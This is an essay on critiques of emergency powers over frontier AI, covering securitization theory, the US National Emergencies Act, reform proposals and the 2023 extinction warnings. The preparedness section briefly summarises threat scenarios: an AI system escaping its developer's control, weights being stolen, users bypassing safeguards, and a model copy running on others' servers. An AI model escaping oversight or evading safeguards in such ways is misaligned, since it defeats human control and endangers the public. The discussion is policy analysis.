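# Critiques of Treating Frontier AI as a Security Emergency

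## What it means to treat AI as an emergency, and who objects

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train these models with large amounts of compute, meaning specialised chips and the processing capacity they provide, and laws often define frontier models by how much compute was used to train them. Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Since 2023, campaigners, government advisers and legislators have proposed letting governments halt, seize or closely monitor frontier systems in an emergency. In 2026, the US government used existing security powers against the AI company Anthropic.

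In 2026, British legislators proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down AI systems in an emergency. A supporter would argue that somebody must be able to stop a system that is doing serious damage if its developer cannot or will not. A civil libertarian would answer that the government would also decide when an emergency begins and ends.

### The four parts of a securitization

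*Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, a 1998 book by the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out a theory of how an issue comes to be treated as an emergency. They call the process securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. The approach is known as the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute where it began.

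In this theory, an issue can be outside politics, inside it, or beyond its usual rules. Governments debate and spend money on issues inside politics under those rules, and an issue moves beyond them when someone declares it a matter of survival. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the school, compares road deaths with terrorism. Traffic kills far more people each year, but societies accept it as a fact of life. Since 2001, by contrast, governments have responded to terrorism with mass surveillance, suspended rights and war. A speech act moved terrorism into the emergency category. The term comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin and means an utterance that performs an action, such as saying "I do" at a wedding.

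Securitization theory calls the person or body that declares an emergency the securitizing actor. This is usually a government, a minister or another influential member of an elite. For AI, scientists and AI company executives have made many of the declarations, most visibly in a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told a US Senate committee that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites his warning among its reasons for government planning.

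The actor speaks on behalf of a referent object, the thing under threat, which must have an accepted claim to survive. Speakers on AI choose either the nation, which might lose to a rival that builds better systems or steals the weights of existing ones, or humanity, which might lose to the AI itself.

An audience then has to accept the claim. Until it does, the actor has made only a "securitizing move". For an AI bill, the audience is a legislature and, behind it, voters. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, doesn't require an audience's acceptance. On this account, a securitization succeeds once an actor has named a threat, the actor or someone under its instruction has changed their behavior, and the actor has justified the change by pointing to that threat. Floyd's version fits some uses of power over AI better than the original, since a government that already has broad security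 statutes can act against a company before it has persuaded anyone outside the executive.

The last element is an extraordinary measure. The 1998 book describes securitization as a move that "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game". A forced shutdown or a seizure of chips would qualify, but a duty to file an annual safety report would not, no matter how alarming the speech that introduced it.

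Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) state in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a successful securitization shows only that the portrayal of a threat was persuasive, not that the threat is real. A government would go through the same steps whether it had correctly foreseen a catastrophe or made one up. So showing that politicians have securitized AI doesn't show that they were wrong to. A critic must also argue that the danger is smaller than they claim, or that the measure is a bad one.

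### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver generally preferred to take issues out of emergency mode, and his slogan was "less security, more politics!" In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), published three years before the book, he attacked the assumption that more security is always better. He used "security" to mean a situation with a threat and a response to it, and "insecurity" to mean a situation with a threat and no response. People who face no such threat do not talk about security at all, and he thought this was the condition to aim for.

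His main reason is that when officials call something a security problem, they claim a special right to deal with it, and the state and its elites ultimately decide how far that right extends. Wæver likens challenging them to playing a game against an opponent who can change the rules at any time. He also doubted that better definitions would help, because there is no neutral account of the people's "true" security to check the officials against. The worry about the British amendment is an example of this problem. In legal terms, the question is who decides that the trigger for an emergency power (the finding or event required before an official can use it) has been met, and who can overturn that decision.

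The example Wæver knew best was Cold War Europe. Communist governments in the East treated almost any contact between their societies and the West as a potential threat to their survival, which gave them a pretext for repression. Western politicians who favoured détente tried to remove the pretext by making those governments feel safer, so that East and West could bargain over trade, travel and human rights. In 1989 this way of justifying repression failed from within, when nobody in the ruling elites wanted to call the country to order. Wæver claims only that détente "arguably" helped, and the case applies only partly to AI. It is good evidence that rulers abuse the language of survival, but the dangers those rulers named were largely their own citizens, so it offers little guidance on handling a dangerous weapon or machine.

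A second, closer example is environmental damage. Wæver advised against treating it as a security issue, partly because, as Buzan had argued, it is mostly unintentional. Security thinking developed around conflicts between adversaries, and it assigns the state the role of defender. Some AI dangers, such as a foreign government stealing model weights, fit that pattern well, but a fault in a widely used model does not fit it at all. A system that pursues goals its developers never chose falls in between, and people who disagree about emergency powers often disagree about whether to think of such a system as an adversary or an accident.

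Later scholars asked what a return to normal politics, or "desecuritisation", would involve. Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, notes that the 1998 book calls it the preferred "long-range option", which leaves room for emergencies in the short run. She finds that the term covers four different outcomes. People may start describing an issue in other terms while the larger conflict remains. A new threat may replace the old one. The parties may resolve the danger, so that open debate can resume. Or the issue may drop out of politics entirely, leaving those still at risk unheard. Supporters of emergency powers for AI fear that last outcome, and some scholars of climate change similarly think that crisis is dire enough to justify securitizing it.

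### When the thing to protect is all humanity

The original theory was mostly about states. States can easily cast one another as threats, and each has a public or an elite to persuade, but a claim made on behalf of the whole world has no clear audience. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) extended the theory to this larger scale with the concept of macrosecuritization, in which one overarching danger takes in and organises many smaller national ones. Nuclear war is an obvious candidate, and so is AI when the speaker means a risk to the human species.

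In *Existential Security*, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears (2020) proposed a framework for states' security policy centred on the survival of humankind. He argued that existing frameworks were poorly suited to man-made threats of extinction or civilisational collapse. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, responded by warning about where such a framework could lead.

They object first to "humanity" as the thing to protect. People have fought for centuries over whom this seemingly inclusive word covers, and colonial powers placed some populations outside it. It also hides how unequally people create and suffer from extreme risks. Whoever defines humanity's interest gains great authority, and Hobson and Corry fear that the result would be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

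They also object to the shift from threats to risks. A threat is direct and close, while a risk is a condition that might allow harm later. Such conditions are everywhere, so an emergency politics aimed at risks has no natural limit. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which considers what it would take to survive technologies that let small groups cause mass destruction. They read it as leading to global surveillance and preemptive policing. Finally, they argue that the habits of security politics, such as secrecy, identifying enemies and taking exceptional measures, developed within nation states. Anyone who applies the idea of security to the whole planet may bring those habits along, perhaps with a world state to carry them out.

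Hobson and Corry's commentary is short and theoretical. They leave open whether existential security will bring necessary collective measures or erode normal politics, and they give no case in which a government took power at home or abroad by invoking human extinction. Bostrom's paper is also far from a legislative proposal. Hobson and Corry do show that acting "for humanity" does not guarantee good conduct, and that a power justified by a mere possibility needs a limit that does not depend on that justification.

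Sears died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, before their article appeared, so any reply has to come from his earlier work. The fullest source is his dissertation, whose abstract appears on a memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. In it, he asks why states so often fail to act against dangers to everyone, and compares the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. Sears found two competing views of the danger. The view that humanity is in danger gives the great powers a reason to restrain themselves together and, where it prevails, "can open space for great power consensus". If the prevailing view is instead that the nation is in danger from its rivals, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the technology, and states put their own power first. Which view prevails depends on how stable the balance of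 power is, who has influence at home, and what leaders believe.

On this account, refusing to speak of humanity could make matters worse, because the most likely replacement is the language of national security. The history of the bomb gives the argument some support. International control failed, the arms race went ahead, and *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) treats the outcome as a cautionary tale of how states adopt a technology that endangers everyone and then cannot give it up. But agreement among great powers does not answer Hobson and Corry's complaint about hierarchy, because the great powers are at the top of it. A pact between Washington and Beijing could reduce the danger from AI and still leave every other country without a say.

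Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells provide a little evidence of how the two stories appear in American discussion of AI. They coded twenty-five texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and counted which themes appeared together. "Catastrophic" appeared with "regulation" 19 times and never with "militarization", while "adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. This is roughly the pattern Sears would expect, but the texts are few, the researchers selected them, and a count of themes measures rhetoric rather than policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that governments should manage AI as a risk within ordinary policymaking. Hobson and Corry would be uneasy even with that, because they think the language of risk is what lets security measures spread.

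### Preparedness, regulation and emergency powers

Planning for an AI emergency, regulating AI companies and giving officials emergency powers are three different policies, though people on both sides often write as if they were a single one. An objection that is strong against one may be weak against another.

Preparedness consists of information, plans, contacts and practice. Wasil and colleagues worked through three scenarios for the US government: a system escapes its developer's control, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they asked how officials would find out and how they could respond. In the first scenario, a company's new model speeds up its AI research tenfold. Some employees are frightened by what they see but do not know whom in government to tell or whether anyone would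 take them seriously.

Most of the recommendations follow from gaps of that kind. The government should regularly interview staff at frontier companies, run a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, set up a unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, write response plans, rehearse them in drills, and settle in advance which agency does what. Developers should secure model weights before the models become dangerous, because a government can do much less once someone has stolen them. The authors claim only that their case is plausible, which is a reasonable standard for setting up a hotline but would be a poor one for justifying a seizure.

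One of their proposals goes further than planning and would place auditors inside AI companies, modeled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, with privileged access to security-relevant information. This oversight would be continuous, and a company could hardly treat it as optional.

China includes preparedness in a wider system for managing emergencies. Its Emergency Response Law divides that work into four phases, which are prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response and rescue, and rebuilding. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI, with ten categories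 of incident and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the first two phases, the only ones that are preparedness in the strict sense, and compare their aim to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They propose that developers commit in advance to test for dangerous capabilities and to add specified protections whenever a model crosses a threshold.

Standing regulation applies all the time, without anyone having to declare an emergency. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. The European Union's code of practice for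 general-purpose models is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. All of these rules address catastrophic risk through ordinary law, which companies can read in advance and legislators can amend.

An emergency power is legal authority that an official gains, or may use with fewer checks, once someone declares an emergency or an imminent danger. The details of drafting matter most: what the trigger is, whether a court can review it, and whether the power has a sunset, a date on which it ends unless renewed. Critics emphasize the sunset because they expect a ratchet, in which powers gained in a crisis outlast it.

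Response planning, incident reporting and emergency powers overlap. Wasil and colleagues suggest that response plans name "red lines" or "triggers", and a plan to stop a dangerous system is of little use if no official has the authority to stop it. Incident reports that companies file under ordinary law could supply the finding that triggers an emergency order. A critic may fairly worry that the harmless measures make the coercive one easier to introduce. Still, a country can hold drills for years without giving anyone the power to seize a data centre, and most objections to seizure do not apply to drills.

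### The critics and their objections

Opposition comes mainly from four groups. Civil-liberties organisations distrust any power that lets officials monitor or silence people with few checks, whatever the technology. AI ethics scholars study what existing systems do to people, for example in policing or hiring. Open-source advocates want developers to be free to publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Economists ask what restrictions cost and which firms profit from them.

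Critics make five objections. The first is that emergency powers give officials more authority than the danger warrants. Another is that the rules protect large companies, which can afford compliance costs that would put a smaller rival out of business. Many critics think the evidence of imminent catastrophe is too weak to support measures this strong. Some add that talk of future disaster draws attention away from harms that are happening now. The last objection is that the monitoring needed to spot an emergency could make surveillance routine for people who have done nothing wrong.

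These critics disagree with one another about both regulation and risk. Many ethics scholars want stricter regulation of AI companies than any government has yet passed, while open-source advocates and many economists want less. Some critics regard talk of extinction as fantasy or marketing, while others take catastrophic risk seriously but do not trust the proposed remedy. A developer of open models and a civil-liberties lawyer may oppose the same bill for largely unrelated reasons, so a clause exempting small developers might satisfy the developer but not the lawyer.

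## The US National Emergencies Act and the claim that emergency powers outlast emergencies

Civil-liberties critics who expect emergency powers over AI to become permanent usually point to the United States. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop emergencies from going on indefinitely. Since then, presidents have declared dozens of national emergencies under the Act, and many are still in force.

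In a history of the Act, Little traces it to a Senate committee's 1973 finding that four emergencies had never legally ended. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one during the banking crisis of 1933, Harry Truman another, and Richard Nixon the other two. Watergate and the bombing of Cambodia had made Congress suspicious of presidential power. The 1976 Act ended the four emergencies and set up a procedure for new ones.

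### How an emergency begins and why it rarely ends

A president declares a national emergency by signing a document, and the Act does not define what counts as an emergency. The declaration activates standby powers that Congress has written into other statutes, but confers none of its own. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts 137 of these provisions, on subjects from military deployment to agriculture. Some let the president freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval, control domestic transport, or shut down communications facilities. Healy, of the libertarian Cato Institute, told Congress in *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers* that most need little more than the president's signature.

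An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The Act's drafters thought this would clear away old emergencies, but as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains, they did not foresee that each president would renew the last one's. *Seven Solutions to Rein In Abuses of Executive Power* (Weiser 2026), quoted in *New Brennan Center Report on Curbing Executive Power* (Somin 2026), counts 51 active emergencies. The oldest is Jimmy Carter's November 1979 declaration on Iran.

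Even missing a renewal deadline seems to change little. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), a list kept by a law and policy institute at New York University, records that another Iran emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House renewed it late. A 1980 declaration appears never to have been renewed or terminated. An emergency protecting Russian assets tied to a uranium deal expired in 2013, but a new emergency declared the year before already protected the same property.

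Under the original Act, Congress could end an emergency by a simple majority in each chamber, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck down this kind of procedure, known as a legislative veto, in 1983. Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019, majorities in both chambers voted to end Donald Trump's emergency at the southern border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the override failed. The Act still lets any member force a vote, but House leaders have used rule changes to block votes on Trump's second-term emergencies. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, when Joe Biden signed a bipartisan resolution he had opposed. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* cites that resolution as a sign of new appetite for restraint.

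Goitein reports that judges in various cases have held or suggested that they cannot review a president's decision to declare an emergency. They are more willing to decide what a statute allows once the president has invoked it. The Supreme Court stopped Biden from cancelling student debt under an emergency power because that power covered only smaller changes to loan terms. A company fighting an AI emergency order would therefore do better to argue that the statute does not authorise the order than to argue that AI is not dangerous.

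### Powers over communications and foreign business

The Communications Act of 1934 contains the standby power that comes closest to letting the president shut down AI services. Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 18* (2020) explains that the president may close radio stations or put them under government control in any national emergency, but may do the same to wire facilities only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. Congress had telephone and telegraph lines in mind, but the wording may also cover internet traffic.

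If it does, a president could cut customers off from an AI model by closing the lines into a data centre. That might contain a system that was spreading over the network, but it would also block a lot of traffic unrelated to AI, and it would not stop a company from training or running a model inside its own building. Critics can cite the provision as an example of how broadly old emergency language can be applied. A supporter of new AI powers could reply that a narrow power, subject to court review, would be better than a president improvising with this one. That reply works only if Congress also limits the older power, since otherwise a new statute would just add to the president's existing emergency powers.

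Most national emergencies have relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It lets the president regulate or prohibit transactions involving foreign countries or foreign nationals in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat". Reason (2025) criticizes later presidents by quoting a House report from the time, which described emergencies as "by their nature rare and brief". According to Goitein, presidents have instead treated IEEPA as a general authority for foreign sanctions from the start, and Congress has largely accepted this.

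IEEPA would be a poor tool for taking over an American AI company. It permits outright seizure only of a foreign enemy's property, and only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked. But a president can use it to restrict a company's foreign customers and investments. In August 2023 Biden declared an IEEPA emergency over American investment in AI and other sensitive technologies in "countries of concern", and Trump renewed it two years later.

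The best-known attempt to stretch IEEPA came in April 2025, when Trump declared trade deficits an emergency and imposed tariffs on nearly every country. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the law does not authorise tariffs. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) notes that the ruling left the law's sanctions powers intact. Goitein had pointed out months earlier that IEEPA lists many economic measures but not tariffs.

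*The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026), from the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, stresses that the decision was narrow. The justices did not settle whether trade deficits were an emergency, or whether a president could use embargoes or quotas for the same purpose. Trump signed an order ending the tariffs on the day of the ruling but renewed the trade emergency a month later, so the declaration has outlasted the measure it was made to support. The foundation also argues that presidents lose little by overreaching, because a declaration takes effect at once and courts are slow.

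### The ratchet argument

The economist Robert Higgs gave the general version of the critics' argument in *Crisis and Leviathan*, a 1987 history of the growth of American government. In his account, a real crisis leads the public to demand action, and officials obtain powers that voters would have refused them in normal times. They tend to govern by command rather than by taxing and spending, partly because the costs of a command are harder to see. When the crisis passes, the government gives up some of its new powers but keeps others. By then agencies have staff and clients, courts have approved measures they once would have struck down, and people are used to the arrangement. Government remains larger than it would have been without the crisis, and officials can use the old powers in the next one. Roosevelt, for example, closed the banks in 1933 under a 1917 law on trading with wartime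 enemies, and Congress later derived IEEPA from the same law.

Higgs allowed for a partial retreat after each crisis, so the end of wartime rationing does not refute his claim. But that allowance makes the claim hard to test, because one would need to know how large the government would have been without the crisis.

The count of 51 active emergencies is weaker evidence of lasting emergency rule than it looks, because most national emergencies are sanctions programmes. Renewing a freeze on a foreign government's assets each year does not put Americans under emergency rule. Goitein finds only five declarations before 2019 that did not rely on IEEPA. All five followed sudden events, such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina, that at least arguably called for immediate action. Emergencies also end more often than critics suggest. The Brennan Center had listed 91 declarations by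 June 2026, so around forty are no longer in force. George H. W. Bush ended the one on South Africa in 1991, and Barack Obama ended the one on Burma in 2016.

Critics have better evidence in how presidents use a declaration once they have it. Biden's student debt plan relied on the Covid-19 emergency. Trump pronounced the "invasion" at the southern border over in 2025, and weeks later used the emergency declaration there to transfer hundreds of miles of federal land to the Defense Department. He has also used his January 2025 energy emergency to support orders on mineral production, the electricity grid and coal power. In each case, the legal emergency continued after the original reason for it had weakened, or was used for something else.

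Goitein's history raises a difficulty for the ratchet argument, though. She finds "surprisingly little abuse" of these powers before 2019, apart from the routine use of IEEPA. If every crisis led presidents to go further, abuse should have built up over those four decades. Instead, presidents seem to have mostly left the powers alone until 2019, when Trump used an emergency to get around Congress's refusal to fund a border wall. Biden tried something similar three years later. Trump then declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term. According to a newspaper analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review, the average since 1981 is about seven in a four-year term.

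For AI, this is in some ways more worrying than a steady ratchet. Ten years of careful use would be weak evidence of how a later president might use the same statute, so legislators would have to judge a power by its text rather than by the habits of whoever holds it. The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* cites Justice Robert Jackson's warning in a 1952 Supreme Court case that such powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

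### Evidence from other countries

Nine in ten countries have emergency rules in their constitutions, according to the Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Policymakers* (2022), but the United States does not. Researchers therefore have many cases to compare.

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. They found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. This is a relative figure, so decline could still be uncommon during emergencies. The association may also not be causal, because wars and insurgencies lead governments to declare emergencies and can damage democracy directly. A leader who already means to weaken the courts or parliament may also declare an emergency to do so.

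Hungary shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Viktor Orbán's government declared a "state of danger" over the pandemic in March 2020, and parliament then let it rule by decree, as Just Security's *Emergency Powers in the Time of Corona…and Beyond* recounts. But Orbán had already been concentrating power for a decade, so the emergency may have sped up Hungary's democratic decline but did not start it.

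The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt partly avoid this problem in *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022) by studying natural disasters, which governments do not choose. They compared countries by how much their constitutions strengthen the executive in an emergency. The more advantages the executive gained, the more people died in a disaster of a given severity. Where governments could declare an emergency more easily, basic rights suffered more afterwards. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected the finding on deaths, and they favour the explanation that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But constitutions are not assigned at random, and countries that give the executive sweeping powers may also have weaker public services, which would by themselves raise the death toll.

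These studies offer little direct guidance on a power confined to one industry, because they deal with national emergencies and constitutional provisions, which can affect elections, protest and the press. A power to suspend one AI model for two weeks would not affect any of these. The studies would be more relevant if a president could use that power to silence a widely used source of information or to punish a company that had criticised the government. They are therefore stronger evidence against a broad AI emergency statute than against a narrow one.

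### Fear of AI before any emergency

*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, an October article by Frazier (2026) for the Cato Institute, argues that growing fear of catastrophic or existential risk from AI threatens to make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers when no emergency has occurred. This concern differs from the ratchet, in which powers invoked during an actual crisis outlast it.

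If that happened, the emergency could not end the way emergencies usually do. Hurricanes pass and wars stop, but the risk that somebody will build a dangerous model will still exist next year. This is the legal version of Hobson and Corry's complaint that emergency politics aimed at risks has no natural limit.

By June 2026 no president had declared an emergency over the risk of an AI catastrophe, though Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a national emergency on AI in a speech. The closest precedent on the Brennan Center's list concerns weapons of mass destruction. George H. W. Bush declared an emergency over the spread of chemical and biological weapons in November 1990. Bill Clinton replaced it with a broader one in 1994, which Trump renewed in November 2025. It responds to a standing danger of catastrophe, much as an AI emergency would, and it has lasted more than thirty years, which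 fits Frazier's argument about duration. But it rests on IEEPA, which is aimed at foreign transactions, and it has not become a general power over American chemists and biologists.

There is also good reason to let officials act before any damage occurs, since an AI system that escapes its developer's control could do serious harm within hours. Frazier's objection is strongest against declarations based on forecasts about the technology as a whole, and weaker against those triggered by evidence about a particular system, such as a failed safety test or a copy found running on somebody else's servers. Officials can check such evidence, judges can review it, and the situation it describes eventually ends.

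### Shorter deadlines and stricter courts

Most reformers would reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress votes to keep it. The Brennan Center, which Somin places well to his left, proposes that declarations expire after 30 days unless Congress approves an extension of up to a year, with a new vote for each further year. Good Authority's *How Congress is pushing back against Trump's unprecedented use of emergency powers* describes the same timetable in the ARTICLE ONE Act, a bill that Republican senator Mike Lee first introduced after the border-wall declaration. The Cato Institute suggests 20 days for most declarations and 90 for those under IEEPA. *Examining Potential Reforms of Emergency Powers* (Canaparo 2022) goes further, proposing that Congress itself declare most emergencies.

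In November 2026 the law professor Ilya Somin proposed a still shorter limit in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, complaining that presidents have too often tried to treat powers meant for unexpected crises as unlimited. According to EconoTimes's summary of the plan, which Somin drew up with the legal scholar Joshua Braver, a declaration would last 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress was in session, and extending it would require new legislation. Actions under IEEPA would end after 30 or 60 days unless Congress extended them, and courts could examine whether the "unusual and extraordinary threat" was real. Somin would also bar the use of IEEPA sanctions against democratic allies and tighten the rules for deploying troops at home.

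The plan gives judges a role, unlike proposals that only change time limits. Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026) presents a chapter by the same two scholars, which argues that reform needs both new legislation and courts that do not defer to the president. The record since 1976 supports this argument. Annual renewal failed because the president can extend the deadline, and a vote in Congress is a weak check when the president's party controls both chambers. A judge with the power to review whether an emergency exists would not depend on a deadline or a vote in Congress.

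Short limits would suit some AI measures better than others. Two weeks might be enough to take a model offline and find out what went wrong, and Congress could extend the order if it wasn't. But some of the harm could not be undone when the order lapsed. A company might lose its customers in those two weeks, and officials who had copied its model weights would still have them. Congress would need separate rules on compensating companies or destroying copied weights. The FRONTIER Act, one of the 2026 proposals for an AI shutdown power, includes time limits.

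In *It's Past Time Congress Reined in the President's Emergency Powers*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) urges lawmakers to support reform whatever they think of a particular declaration, and conservative groups have signed joint letters with the ACLU. Committees in both chambers approved versions of the ARTICLE ONE Act in 2024 with only one vote against, but according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation, nobody had reintroduced the bill by May 2026.

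### Whether an emergency can justify lasting change

Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos, law professors at Berkeley, think the critics' account is incomplete. Their law review article "Emergency Powers for Good" starts from the usual legal test, which they describe in a Lawfare summary as allowing emergency powers only to restore society to its condition before the crisis, by transparent, necessary and proportional means. They think this test poorly suits a period of pandemics, energy shocks and deadlocked legislatures. Governments already use crises to make lasting changes. The European Union, for instance, used emergency powers to roughly double its budget. Chachko and Linos want courts to accept a few such "transformative" measures and reject the rest.

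They replace necessity and proportionality with two conditions. The first is broad consensus, meaning real agreement across parties and political institutions. The second is an enhanced rule against discrimination, under which a measure fails if it falls disproportionately on vulnerable groups, even indirectly. They keep the usual requirements of a severe crisis, a clear procedure and a time limit. Of their three American examples, George W. Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes, while Trump's border wall and Biden's student debt plan fail.

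Schmidt and Kimbrell, two analysts at Americans for Prosperity Foundation, criticize the idea in *Unlawful Actions for Good*. They argue that consensus in a crisis is artificial, because people rally behind their leader, opponents keep quiet for fear of seeming disloyal, and judges defer. A transformative measure, by definition, remains after that consensus fades. They also dispute the example of the car rescue, since the Senate had voted down a bailout, many Republicans opposed one, and the money Bush used was meant for financial institutions. They say that legislation is the Constitution's own test of consensus, and that this test is deliberately harder to pass.

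Chachko and Linos, in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, reply that their critics ignored the second condition, which is partly meant to detect agreement produced by fear. They add that their test is for courts in stable democracies, supplements existing legal limits, and keeps the time limit to protect against entrenchment. They concede that Congress never explicitly authorised the car rescue, but they give weight to the support it had from the president, the president-elect and the leaders of both parties.

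The reply only partly answers the objection. A rule against discrimination would block measures driven by panic about migrants or a religious minority, but not a mistaken measure that burdens everyone. An order halting all large AI training runs would probably satisfy the rule, however weak the evidence for the danger. The time limit does not solve the problem either, because transformative measures are meant to have lasting effects.

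Chachko and Linos's framework would not apply to every AI emergency order. Switching off a malfunctioning system restores the earlier situation, so the older test of necessity and proportionality fits it well. A president who used an emergency to set up a permanent licensing system for AI developers would be attempting the kind of change they have in mind, and would need support from both parties to pass their test. Schmidt and Kimbrell would answer that a president with that much support should ask Congress for a law.

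## The 2023 extinction warnings and the neglect of present harms

The fear of AI catastrophe that Frazier describes reached a wide public in the spring of 2023, when two groups of scientists and executives published warnings. AI ethics scholars objected to both warnings, but for a different reason than the civil libertarians. They worried mainly that talk of extinction would let companies escape responsibility for harm their products were already causing.

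### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

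The signatories called for a government moratorium in one sentence. They did not say which law a government would use, who would decide that the voluntary pause had failed, or what would end the ban. They asked for "at least" six months, with no upper limit. Most of their other requests were for ordinary regulation, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, watermarks on synthetic media, audits, and liability for harm caused by AI.

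The second warning was a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued on 30 May, lists Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed.

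The statement did not propose any laws or powers. The Center for AI Safety says on its *Statement on AI Risk* page that it kept the wording short so that experts could voice a concern they found hard to raise. This made the statement easy to sign, but also let politicians use it to support almost any policy. The statement does not mention harms that AI already causes, though the press release calls for action on them.

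Officials soon took up the language. In September 2023, European Commission president von der Leyen (2023) read the whole sentence to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* and proposed a global scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses risk, notes that the question of extinction also reached the White House and Downing Street in the months before Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. However, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

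### The ethics scholars' reply

The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental impact of large language models. Its authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter within days. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

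PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes four critics of the letter on the harms that concerned them: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media spreading prejudice and making public information less reliable, and power becoming concentrated in a few hands. The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

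The anger has a practical basis, since a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have left GPT-4 and every weaker system in use. It would not have directly helped someone rejected by a biased hiring program, although it might have given regulators some time.

Critics of the two warnings tend to combine three claims. They say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, that it shifts responsibility from companies to machines, and that AI companies profit from it. One of these claims can be true without the others. A newspaper could print extinction stories every week and still hold companies to account, and a company could profit from seeming to own a dangerously powerful product even if nobody forgot about bias.

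### Whether companies gain from talk of extinction

The fullest case that the 2023 extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) starts with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives found a new method, which is to exaggerate future danger. This makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers of the technology can control it.

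Much of the evidence is about timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement and "a few seconds later" praised voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. Kayser-Bril also points out that none of the executives who signed the pause letter paused.

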